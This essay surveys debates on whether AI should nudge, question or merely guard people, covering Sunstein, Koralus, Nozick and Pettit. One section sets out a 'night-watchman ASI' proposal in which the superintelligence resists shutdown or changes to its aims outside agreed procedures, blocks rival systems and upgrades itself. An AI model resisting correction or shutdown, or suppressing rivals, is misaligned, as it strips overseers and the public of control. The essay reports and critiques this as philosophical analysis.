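Sunstein's examples are mostly purchases and pensions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is more ambitious. It argues that work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals, has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected how AI could help people live well. It compares this work to twentieth-century psychology, in which psychologists learned to diagnose illness but could not tell from their diagnoses what a good life was.

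Laukkonen and colleagues picture the possible behaviour of an AI system as a landscape with pits. Safety rules keep the system out of the pits, but most of the remaining ground is only "not-unsafe", and nothing draws the system toward behaviour that does people good. A system could pass every safety check and still flatter its users, waste their time or state falsehoods with confidence. Developers can correct such faults one by one, sometimes only after the harm is done. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a system trained to support its users' flourishing might never develop some of these faults, because flattery, for example, does not help anyone to flourish. They draw an analogy with findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms.

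They define a positively aligned system as one that remains safe and cooperative while also actively supporting human and ecological flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies oversee such systems, so that no single institution decides what is good for everyone.

Laukkonen and colleagues include the last few adjectives because they see the danger of paternalism. A system built to promote flourishing becomes paternalistic if its designers build in hidden assumptions about the good life, push users toward a narrow set of values and defend the pressure as kindness. The group therefore distinguishes consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. A woman who asks her assistant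 to mention her unfinished novel whenever she opens a video app has consented to guidance. If the company that made the assistant decides for her that novels are better than videos, that is imposition. People who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to have one.

This works well for the novelist because she said what she wanted. Someone who asks only for help to live better has consented to guidance, but the system has to decide most of what "better" means. Laukkonen and colleagues also let both communities and individuals choose the goals, and the two may disagree. If the village wants the diving songs in its children's lessons and one mother wants them kept from her son, it is not clear whose choice should count.

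### The argument that guidance is inevitable

Anyone uneasy about all this may want an AI that stays out of people's choices altogether. Sunstein argued in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), writing about governments, that staying out is not possible. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes the argument in order to answer it. As Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, presents it, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

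1. People always choose in some setting. The options come in some order and some wording, and something happens if the chooser does nothing.
2. The setting affects what they choose.
3. Leaving the present setting alone is as much a decision as designing a new one. Sunstein thinks that the distinction between acting and failing to act is mistaken here and "possibly incoherent".
4. Choice architecture and nudges are therefore inevitable, and it is pointless to object to them in general.
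5. Many nudges promote welfare, autonomy or dignity, and some may even be obligatory. The sensible question is which ones to use, and officials must avoid illegitimate aims and manipulation and be open about what they do.

Retirement plans show how hard it is to avoid influencing people's choices. An employer can enrol everyone and let them leave, or enrol nobody and let them join, and either policy nudges people to stay where they are. It can also require everyone to answer yes or no before continuing. That removes the default, but it is slightly coercive, and the order of the two options could still sway some people.

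Koralus denies that settings always matter as much as the second premise requires. Psychologists have to work hard to find framing effects, which are differences in choice caused by how the same options are presented. Some of these effects shrink with practice. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but this tendency is weaker in experienced traders. For many choices, a wide range of wordings would give about the same result, so the designer has no influence worth worrying about. He grants that some choices need a default, because nobody has the attention to consider every choice.

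In answer to the third premise, Koralus argues that even if individual morality made no distinction between acts and omissions, any government that is not totalitarian has to make one, because there are many things it has no right to stop. A state that held itself responsible for every bad meal it failed to prevent would see no limit to what it could interfere in.

Koralus also objects that Sunstein uses "architecture" too broadly. Sunstein counts even a gust of wind and a full moon as choice architecture, because they affect what people do. Koralus replies that we might as well call the uncharted parts of the Amazon garden architecture and conclude that gardening is inevitable. Similarly, many old towns grew street by street without a plan, and calling this urban planning would not show that the residents had always lived under planners or that they should welcome one now.

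These replies are stronger against a government than against an AI assistant. A person who asks an assistant which car to buy wants an answer, and the island's music service, like the cafeteria, has no neutral order to use. However, this is not enough for Sunstein to defend guidance, because the service does not have to pick the order that will make the islanders give up diving. It could rank songs by what each listener asks for, or let listeners set the rule. These rankings would also affect the culture, perhaps badly, but the service would not be steering it.

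### How well human-designed nudges work

Researchers have tried to measure how much settings matter, and their estimates have shrunk over the last few years. As Dung (2025) reports in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, about the same as raising someone's IQ by six and a half points. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so this average is probably too high. When Mertens and colleagues corrected for a moderate amount of this publication bias, their estimate fell to 0.31.

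Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought that publication bias was severe. They reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of the bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. They ran it first on all the results, then on only the most precise result from each study. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. "Information" nudges change the description of the options, "structure" nudges change their arrangement (including defaults), and "assistance" nudges help people carry out what they already intend.

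| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis slightly overstates these results. Across all the results, a model with no average effect fits the data about as well as a model with one, and the most precise results favour a real effect by about three to one. The evidence against an effect is strong for information nudges, moderate for assistance nudges and inconclusive for structure nudges. Effects also varied widely within every type, so particular nudges may work well. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data quite differently from Mertens and colleagues. Dung writes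 that Mertens and colleagues did not dispute any of their critics' substantive objections.

DellaVigna and Linos avoided most of the problem by obtaining the complete records of two American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* gives their figures. The units had run 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, and the average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0 per cent over the control group. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33.4 per cent. The units' trials had about 10,000 participants on average, compared with 484 in the journal trials. An increase of 1.4 points is small but real, and can be worth having when the nudge is a cheap change to a letter.

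These findings are a problem for both sides. Sunstein can say that the average effect would be low if mass nudges miss the people who need them, but nobody has yet shown that personalising nudges recovers the missing effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, supports him better. It reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, as it should if nudges mostly help people like Edna. Koralus cites the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues against Sunstein, yet he also warns that nudging by AI could become a kind of soft totalitarianism. A technique that hardly works could not do that, so his warning has to rest on what AI adds to nudging, such as its reach into every decision and its ability to hold a conversation.

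Dung argues that weak nudges are not harmless, because a less effective nudge brings smaller benefits while some of the moral objections to it remain just as strong. If influencing people in a way that escapes public control is wrong, it is still wrong when few of them respond.

### What personalised guidance could cost

A health agency may put an ugly warning on a can of soda. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that showed them such warnings if they disliked them. He concludes that personalised versions of many familiar nudges make sense only if someone other than the user partly controls the assistant.

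If so, the public needs some way to hold that person to account, and personalisation makes this harder. People can complain together about a warning they all see, but if the assistant warns one person about sugar and not her neighbour, the two have no common experience to argue from. Koralus imagines an extreme case in which everyone receives entirely different nudges. All they share is a general notice that their assistants may nudge them, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Sunstein himself says that officials owe citizens transparency, so this objection relies on a standard he accepts. On the island, a girl who never hears a diving song has no reason to suspect anything if every other playlist is different too.

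Koralus also worries about how people learn. Science and markets improve because many people try different things, see what happens and adjust, and no central body decides the outcome in advance. He thinks this capacity for correction matters more than whether any present arrangement is right. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a final-salary pension, so they had little need to plan. When those pensions became rarer, the habit of taking whatever the employer offered began to hurt them. Automatic enrolment repairs the immediate damage, but employees still get no practice in planning, and the new default may one day be wrong too.

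A central AI adviser could do this across most of life. It works from a model of the world, and the more often people see their options through that model, the less often they encounter evidence that would show it to be wrong. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an adviser that helps with all of them may shape the standards people use to judge its advice. Companies could also tailor what they do to the adviser's single set of criteria, much as they now adjust their websites to rank well in search engines.

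Some evidence suggests that help can weaken a skill. Cosmos Institute cites Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. This suggests that people can get better results at each step while learning less, though the finding concerns schoolwork, and judgement about careers or pensions may not decline in the same way.

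The argument about learning also suggests why the AI's songs might be worse for the island's children than their grandparents' songs. The older songs could change in response to events. After a bad year, a singer might write a bitter ballad about a drowned boy, and it might catch on. An AI that has already decided what the island should admire in thirty years would promote or suppress the ballad according to its plan. But divers kept dying while the island relied on its traditional songs. As Sunstein observes, a custom can last without being good for anyone. Koralus claims only that unplanned processes are necessary for people to do well, which leaves room for deliberate correction.

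### An AI that asks questions

Koralus proposes an alternative based on the method of Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs until they found the weak points for themselves. A question can lead someone to change her mind by her own judgment, whoever asks it. Suppose a man thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks him about a person who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Her belief that it is noon is true and has some justification, but most people would not say that she knows it. If the man then gives up his definition, his new view is as much his own as the old one was.

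Koralus calls the aim of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questions. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering every question in an appropriate range. She need not consider them all, which would paralyse her, but she should respond to those that come up. The test also shows what is wrong with some nudges. Koralus describes a hurried customer on a food app who would order fish and vegetables, and would stand by that order on reflection. A banner asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. The customer worries about missing out and orders that instead, for a reason he would reject if he stopped to think. The banner is also a question, so phrasing advice as questions does not by itself protect anyone.

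Koralus's model for the AI is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions in a subject and then helps them reach a considered view. The students may never learn what the tutor thinks, and may end up disagreeing. To keep such a system from becoming someone else's tool, Koralus wants users to own and control it, with strict privacy. Its questions would come from many communities of inquiry that each user chooses to join, and different systems would compete for users.

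Choosing the questions is still a form of guidance. A hesitant twenty-year-old diver may go home if the AI asks her to imagine her parents at her funeral, or jump if it asks whether she will regret at sixty that she never did. Both questions are fair, and she could easily act on whichever she hears last. Koralus acknowledges much of this. The tutor's own view guides which questions come up, and the tutor will at least raise those that this view answers best. The student's protection is her freedom to answer them differently.

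This protects the diver in a way the songs do not, because the diver can see the question, dispute it and ask why the AI raised it. The strength of that protection depends on the range of questions, though, and Koralus says nobody can ever fully settle which range is appropriate. He looks to communities of truth-seekers to work it out over time. The diver's community is the village that sings about the dive, and perhaps nobody there has ever thought to ask whether a place in the songs is worth a life. An AI would help preserve the village's values if it used only the village's questions, and would put pressure on them if it brought in questions from elsewhere.

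Sunstein could therefore reply that his critic's approach still requires selection, but of questions rather than answers. If a user will put up with only three questions, something has to select them. Once both sides accept that selection is unavoidable, Sunstein can adopt most of the Socratic safeguards. He already imagines users choosing between a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" one, and he could add an engine that asks questions before it recommends anything. The user could own it, set its standards and switch it off. Engines could also publish their rules for personalising advice, so that people who see different nudges could still argue about the same rule. Ted would buy an assistant that shows unpleasant warnings if it got him to stop smoking. A tired worker choosing a pension at ten at night may not want a tutorial, and Koralus himself grants that nobody can examine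 every choice.

This reply seems good for choosing cars and pensions, where the user has aims before the engine starts. It helps much less with the islanders, whose aims came from songs the AI chose for them. When people's preferences depend on the nudge, Sunstein suggests finding out what informed, active choosers would pick, but every islander he could ask grew up with either the old songs or the new ones.

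## The case for an AI that only prevents grave harm

A guardian AI would stop the man who pushes people off the cliff. It would let the islanders decide which songs spread and would not interfere with their culture, even the parts that get divers killed. The best-known model for this kind of restraint is the minimal state in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that the only justifiable state is one that protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does very little else. Such a state may not force some citizens to help others or forbid an activity for a person's own good, so it would let a diver who understands the risks dive.

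### Nozick's framework for utopia

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reconstructs Nozick's argument as starting from the fact that people lead separate lives. A woman may sensibly have a tooth pulled to avoid worse pain later, because she bears the pain and also gets the benefit. Nozick denies that a society may likewise harm some people whenever others gain more, because society is not a person who receives the gain, and sacrificing one individual benefits someone else. He therefore treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person no matter how much good would come of it. An AI whose only goal was to minimise deaths might drown one islander to save five. Nozick's constraints would forbid this, so a guardian AI that followed his theory would need limits on its methods as well as a short list of duties.

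Nozick adds that he rules out only coercive ways of helping people. That doesn't rule out an AI that changes what people want by choosing songs, which coerces nobody. His account of utopia gives a better reason not to interfere with the songs.

Nozick lists several dozen very different people, among them Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and finds it incredible that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks utopia would have to be a framework in which people join whatever communities they like and nobody imposes a vision on anyone else. The communities need not be liberal, and the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes his remark that perhaps none of them would choose to be. One might hold all property in common, and another might build its public life around worship. The framework requires only that nobody force people to join or stay. If the diving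 island were one of many, a neighbouring island could forbid the dive and teach its children to think it stupid. A guardian AI would protect both islands and safe travel between them.

Nozick also compares two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, people work out what the best society would be and then build it. He asks readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether any of the reasons we smile at them also apply to us. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In his framework, people do the filtering themselves by leaving communities they dislike or changing them. Filtering takes less knowledge than design, because people can recognise what to reject without knowing what the best result would look like. They can also revive an abandoned idea when conditions change.

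Nozick insisted that people must actually try out the ideas rather than simulate them on a computer. A superintelligence might weaken that claim if it could predict in detail how a community would turn out. But the filter also depends on what people themselves want. In Nozick's model, people imagine worlds and may leave one for another. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live. As Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, nobody may specify what the inhabitants of an imagined world prefer, a condition that bears directly on the songs. Without it, anyone could make a world stable by filling it with people who think it the best one possible.

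The AI in case (d) does nearly the same thing to real people, so their contentment in year thirty is poor evidence that the island has improved. Nozick's filter works only if whoever protects the communities does not also shape what people want from them. If a community holds its members captive, or the AI steers their culture, the fact that they stay no longer shows that they approve. A defender of a guardian AI can therefore forbid it to steer culture for the same reason that the AI forbids communities to hold members captive.

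### The night-watchman proposal

The minimal state is also called the night-watchman state. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies the idea to world politics. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. An AI alignment researcher made the proposal, and spent a week thinking about it at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

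The researcher assumes that several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build ASI and that war between them is possible. In this scenario, people go within a year or two from making most important decisions with little help from AI to sharing the world with a superintelligence. Developers have more or less learned how to build AI systems they can trust, but the world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one country had it, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid falling permanently behind. The leading powers would therefore agree, perhaps by treaty, to build one ASI whose job is to keep the peace.

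The ASI's main duty is to stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first tell Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave one-off murders to national governments. The powers might have to write exceptions into the agreement, and the researcher reluctantly accepts that China could insist on one for Taiwan.

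The ASI has to watch the world to do this. The researcher wants its surveillance to be minimally intrusive and guesses that it could detect bioterrorism fairly easily, but gives few details. One commenter suggested that AI inspectors could search more widely than human ones, because their operators could wipe everything from their memories except a report on weapons. Another replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that later officials would be tempted to use the searches for other things.

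The ASI would also prevent anyone from building a rival, either by blocking training runs that might produce a comparable system or by auditing the new system to make sure it would not do anything the ASI would have to prevent. Because the ASI would keep improving itself, it could let others build more capable systems over time. It might earn money in the world economy to pay for its upgrades. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures settled in advance. The ban on rivals and the resistance to shutdown are only means of keeping the peace, but the same reasoning could justify suppressing almost any independent power, since it might one day threaten the ASI.

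The powers would first negotiate a document setting out the ASI's duties. They would then check that its training followed the document and that nobody had hidden a back door. If a rule was unclear, a panel of people, AI systems or both could settle its meaning, as courts do with laws. Alternatively, the ASI could simulate such a panel, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by how much power each has. Changing its duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. The rules would not name the United States or China, because neither may matter much in a hundred years. The researcher regards the ASI as a transition. Countries might later form a world government, and the ASI would not prevent this unless some of them used coercion.

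### Duties that require judgements about fairness

Stopping an invasion or an engineered pandemic is clearly harm prevention. Other cases are borderline. One commenter asked, for example, what the ASI should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. But people can recognize that releasing a lethal virus is a grave harm without a theory of the good life.

Some of the other duties are harder to justify this way. The researcher wants the ASI to stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other great powers all of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way apart from Earth. The treaty should not bind anyone now, because the rulers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up. For the same reasons, the ASI would stop a country that bought a similar claim today and launched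 probes to settle it. Stopping the country may well be right, even though it is not attacking anyone. But the ASI has to decide who may consent on behalf of people not yet born, and the researcher has no full account of when such claims should become acceptable. A commenter thought the duty unnecessary because later powers ignore absurd treaties, as most of the world ignored the one in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. Ignoring the treaty would help less if the probes were already out of reach.

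The ASI would also prevent other kinds of lock-in, where an arrangement becomes permanent. The researcher's example is a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. To prevent lock-in, the ASI would have to distinguish a tyranny from an arrangement that people want to last, such as a constitution that is deliberately hard to amend.

Underhanded bargaining raises a similar difficulty. The researcher would not let the United States threaten to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Most people would call that extortion, but a commenter observed that nearly all bargaining uses some leverage, so the ASI would have to decide which threats are fair. The same commenter doubted that any great power would sign away the right to make such threats. Propaganda would be even harder to judge, because the ASI would have to decide what should be allowed to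 influence a culture.

If the powers dropped these duties, the ASI might keep the peace perfectly while one country took most of the future for itself, but keeping them means the ASI has to judge what is fair between nations. Another commenter, who had independently proposed a "Guardian AI", would limit it to guarding against rival superintelligences and weapons that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses, arguing that general peacekeeping is much harder. This guardian would be easier to specify, but it would not stop armies from invading.

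### Rules that fade into the background

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". It would vanish altogether once people no longer needed it. Some of his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He also believed that people are happier when they steer their own lives, an idea he returned to in *Free to Optimize*.

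But Yudkowsky refused to program this picture into an AI, because he thought developers should not build in their own ideals. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, so far as those wants agree, and take its values from that. He was therefore only guessing that the AI would show restraint, and it would guide people if they turned out on reflection to want a guide.

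The economist Robin Hanson replied that a preference for whatever such a process chooses is still the designers' own preference, and that many people would regard an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even though both act on their own values. This is a good defence of dividing the pie fairly, but it does not explain who gave the divider the right to do so. The night-watchman proposal partly addresses this, since the major powers would agree to the ASI before anyone built it, though smaller countries would have to live with the major powers' decision.

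Later forum essays took the comparison with laws of nature more literally. Everything people do obeys physics, yet they still make their own decisions. According to *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, they would still make their own decisions if a superintelligence controlled the world around them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that one of the superintelligence's aims could be to avoid coercing people, so that it constrains them as physics does without directing them.

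The comparison with physics shows that people can live under exact rules and still make their own decisions. However, physics has no aims and does not respond to anyone's plans. An AI that stops murders has to respond to plans, and it could also choose its rules so that certain ways of life gradually became attractive. People would still make their own decisions, but the AI would be steering them. It could also keep nearly all resources for itself without coercing anyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely future in which people live well on a tiny share of the reachable universe's resources, while AI systems permanently hold the rest.

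*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* goes further and proposes a standard for when a decision is legitimately a person's own. It compares her real decisions with what she would decide across all the lives she might have led, taken together. These include lives without a superintelligence or skilled swindler, but exclude any in which something rewrites her brain. By this standard, the islanders' contentment in year thirty matters much less, because their actual lives under the AI's songs are at most a few among many. But someone has to choose which lives count. The essay leaves most of that choice to the person within the imagined lives, and she might choose differently depending on whether she grew up with the dive. A commenter raised the more practical problem that people who can always defer to a superintelligence may never learn to control their short-term urges, so their agency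 could shrink without any interference.

### Why stop at preventing harm?

If developers could build an ASI that reliably keeps the peace, they could perhaps build one that makes people flourish. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal thought building the second kind might be the better plan.

One reason for an AI to keep the peace and do no more is that nobody knows well enough what flourishing is. In a podcast that Wiblin summarises, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that philosophers' utopias quickly start to look dystopian. He also thinks that a society that only fixes obvious problems one at a time could overlook a threat to its existence. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself toward something truly good. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left room to experiment with what to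 decide.

Moral uncertainty alone does not favour a guardian, because someone who is unsure whether the dive is worth a life has reason to worry about allowing it as well as ending it. The case from uncertainty is stronger when many communities try different things. If one island dives and another does not, people can visit both, compare them and move. An AI that led every island to the same ideal would remove the evidence against that ideal, which is Koralus's worry about a central adviser. But gathering that evidence means letting some divers die, and they may not have volunteered for an experiment.

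Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a guardian than on a vision of the good. Nozick expected nearly every utopian to accept his framework eventually, because each believes that good and rational people would freely choose their own utopia. Missionaries could preach under it, and imperialists, who want to impose their way of life by force, could found a community and run it as they pleased but could not conquer others. Bader defends the framework as common ground, but only for what people want for their own communities, since no arrangement can satisfy everyone's wishes about how others should live. People could choose their community but not the framework itself, and Bader quotes a critic, Fowler, who says that communities would see the minimal state as forcing its ideals on them.

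The night-watchman proposal relies more on fear, because each power would rather have peace than risk a war it might lose. A commenter noted that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, which influences what countries accept. If the ASI bans war, the powers must agree on a new last resort. On Earth they could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody owns space yet, so the founders might have to settle some of the questions they hoped to leave for later.

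The last reason is reversibility. If an AI stops an attack, people can still change their minds about nearly everything else, whereas the islanders cannot easily recover the wish to dive after thirty years of selected songs. But the night-watchman ASI could itself be hard to reverse. A single major power that liked the arrangement could refuse to retire it, and the ASI would resist anyone who tried to switch it off without a consensus. One commenter called the proposal mass disempowerment and lock-in. Another thought it alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and would prefer several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them. The founders could also give the ASI a fixed term, so that keeping it rather than retiring it would require agreement, though every country would then know when the peace might end. Either way, everyone would live under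 its power in the meantime, which people who object to domination would still consider wrong.

### Would an ethical AI police people's values?

Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, doubt that a safe AI could remain a mere guardian. Humans often treat one another and other sentient creatures terribly. An AI that copied human behaviour would amplify these faults, so for safety's sake we should want it to be ethically better than we are. But such an AI may also discourage lapses that we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group over strangers. It might do this so skilfully that people don't notice the limits on their behaviour, and Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

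Price and Vold concede that losing the freedom to behave badly is sometimes progress, citing slavery, child labour and smoking in restaurants. All three harm other people, although smoking does so less gravely. A guardian that prevents only grave harm could therefore stop slavery and child labour and still let people favour their cousins for jobs. Defenders of such a guardian can reply that an AI may have excellent moral judgement without enforcing all of it, much as a good judge may despise a man's conduct and still find that he broke no law.

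Such an AI may be difficult to build. Price and Vold argue that general intelligence and moral authority are inseparable, and the night-watchman's duties support their view, since policing extortion or lock-in requires moral judgement. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal also cited evidence that training an AI in one kind of good or bad behaviour tends to change its behaviour more widely. A well-aligned guardian would therefore probably have many values besides keeping the peace, and could not be politically neutral. The commenter concluded that several systems should check one another.

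Price and Vold's example of a hospital shows how a task that seems limited can expand. An AI that allocates a health system's resources might be fairer and more efficient than people are, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. The AI would also improve the doctors' morals, without anyone having asked it to, by taking over decisions in which they might have played favourites.

### What a guardian would permit

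The opposite complaint is that a guardian allows too much. The night-watchman ASI would prevent a genocide but leave a single murder to the state, even if the police there never investigate murders of women. A commenter asked who could intervene when a government brutally oppresses its citizens, or when it attacks a regional group that then tries to secede. The ASI could act under its duty to prevent lock-in if the government used AI to make itself permanent, but an ordinary, inefficient tyranny might escape its attention.

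This departs significantly from Nozick, whose minimal state protects each person from force. A guardian AI that followed him would have to stop a husband from beating his wife. The researcher says only that nation-states can deal with small crimes in conventional ways. Aiming at larger threats also has practical advantages. Governments would probably be more willing to accept an ASI that does not replace their police. The ASI would also need less surveillance, because it could notice an army without seeing inside every home, whereas preventing more private cruelty would require watching more of private life.

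Nozick's usual answer to a bad community is that people may leave it. Bader shows that if moving is expensive, people may stay in a community they dislike, so their staying does not show that it suits them. A guardian could reduce the problem by protecting anyone who tries to leave and perhaps by paying for the journey. This would do little for a six-year-old, who cannot decide to emigrate, or for farm animals, which cannot leave. Price and Vold warn against teaching an AI that not all suffering matters. If a guardian counted animal suffering as grave harm, it would have to close most factory farms, and many people would regard that as policing their values.

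Some cruelty involves no force. Suppose a father on the diving island tells his son every night that a boy who will not dive is worthless. The boy is free to leave at eighteen. A guardian that kept silent until then would respect the family's way of life, but by then the boy might want to dive more than anything else.

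## The objection that a benevolent AI still dominates

Suppose a guardian AI does everything its makers promised. It stops massacres, leaves local culture alone and never exceeds its duties. Some philosophers think the people it protects would still be unfree. They draw on republicanism, a tradition of political thought that began in ancient Rome, and especially on Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender. For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination, and a person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to superintelligent AI and concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

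### Freedom under a kind master

The traditional example is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order and lets him go wherever he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with a person's choices, the slave is free for as long as this lasts. Republicans reject that conclusion because he can do as he likes only while his master lets him.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) explains the difference with an image from Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference. Berlin thought that a choice is free only if all its doors are open, including doors the person does not want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut the doors. On the island, both philosophers would see a loss of freedom if the AI made everyone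 lose interest in diving and then fenced off the cliff, even though the fence would frustrate nobody. If the AI left the path open but could close it tomorrow, only Pettit would see a loss of freedom.

Sparrow takes his definition of domination from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

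In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says an agent interferes if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone understands an option, so soft control can count as interference. It is still unclear whether choosing genuine songs is manipulation. But an AI that runs the island's music service could also use it to spread lies about the cliff, and having that capacity is enough for domination.

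In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if an agent can choose it at will and nothing makes the agent respect what the affected people consider their interests. Interference can therefore be arbitrary without being random or unreasonable. In his recent work the word means roughly "unchecked". This lets republicans accept laws and taxes, because a government can interfere without dominating if citizens can effectively contest its decisions. Pettit wanted every idea that guides a state to be open to challenge.

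The definition also refers to "certain choices". For Pettit, the serious complaint concerns only basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving home or changing jobs, which everyone in a society can exercise at the same time. An AI that could only close one cliff would hardly dominate the islanders, but one that could disarm an invading army could probably interfere with almost anything they do.

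Nobody can have absolute protection from other people, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" as a standard for how much is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a defiant slave who stares back still fails. Sparrow treats the test more as a measure of whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships accurately. That assumption would be unsafe if an AI could shape how people felt about it.

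### Why friendliness is not enough

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many of those who worry about superintelligence have since concentrated on making it friendly, so that it would care about human interests. Sparrow thinks they have overlooked what is wrong with being a pet. His argument runs roughly as follows:

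1. A person is free only if her ability to act as she chooses does not depend on the goodwill of someone more powerful.
2. She therefore lacks freedom whenever another agent can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if it never does.
3. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest its use, and can stop it when the reasons for it fail to convince them.
4. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
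5. Such an AI would therefore dominate people, however friendly it was.
6. A concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might go further by asking people what they want, listening to their debates and carrying out their decisions, as an executive does for a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can clearly be a useful tool. But a government has to do more than listen. Citizens who reject its reasons can in the end overthrow it, whereas an AI that nobody could overthrow would consult people only as long as it chose to.

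Another reply is that developers might guarantee the AI would never want to act against us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks we would be at the AI's mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to. People would keep their freedom only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed to be incapable of wanting to. He doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with fixed desires would be an agent at all. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous, because its permanent idea of our interests might differ from ours.

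This exception is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to contest power. An AI that could not want to harm anyone might be perfectly safe, but if it decided that diving was against the islanders' interests, they could do no more about that decision than before.

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit it. He takes this claim from the writers he criticises, and calls it an article of faith among them. His argument would not apply if people could switch the AI off, but it does apply to the night-watchman ASI, which would resist any shutdown outside the agreed procedure. Sparrow also allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, provided we recognise this as a threat to our freedom.

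### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether that would be so bad. To show why the question matters, he compares building one to boarding a flight. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because they will normally arrive safely. Nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we can decide against building one without working out the odds that it would be friendly, at least if the alternatives are no worse.

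Luck then applies the argument to God instead of the AI. If we should want nothing to dominate us, and God would dominate us, then we should want God not to exist. The argument only requires a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI. It applies even if God never intervenes in the world, as long as God could.

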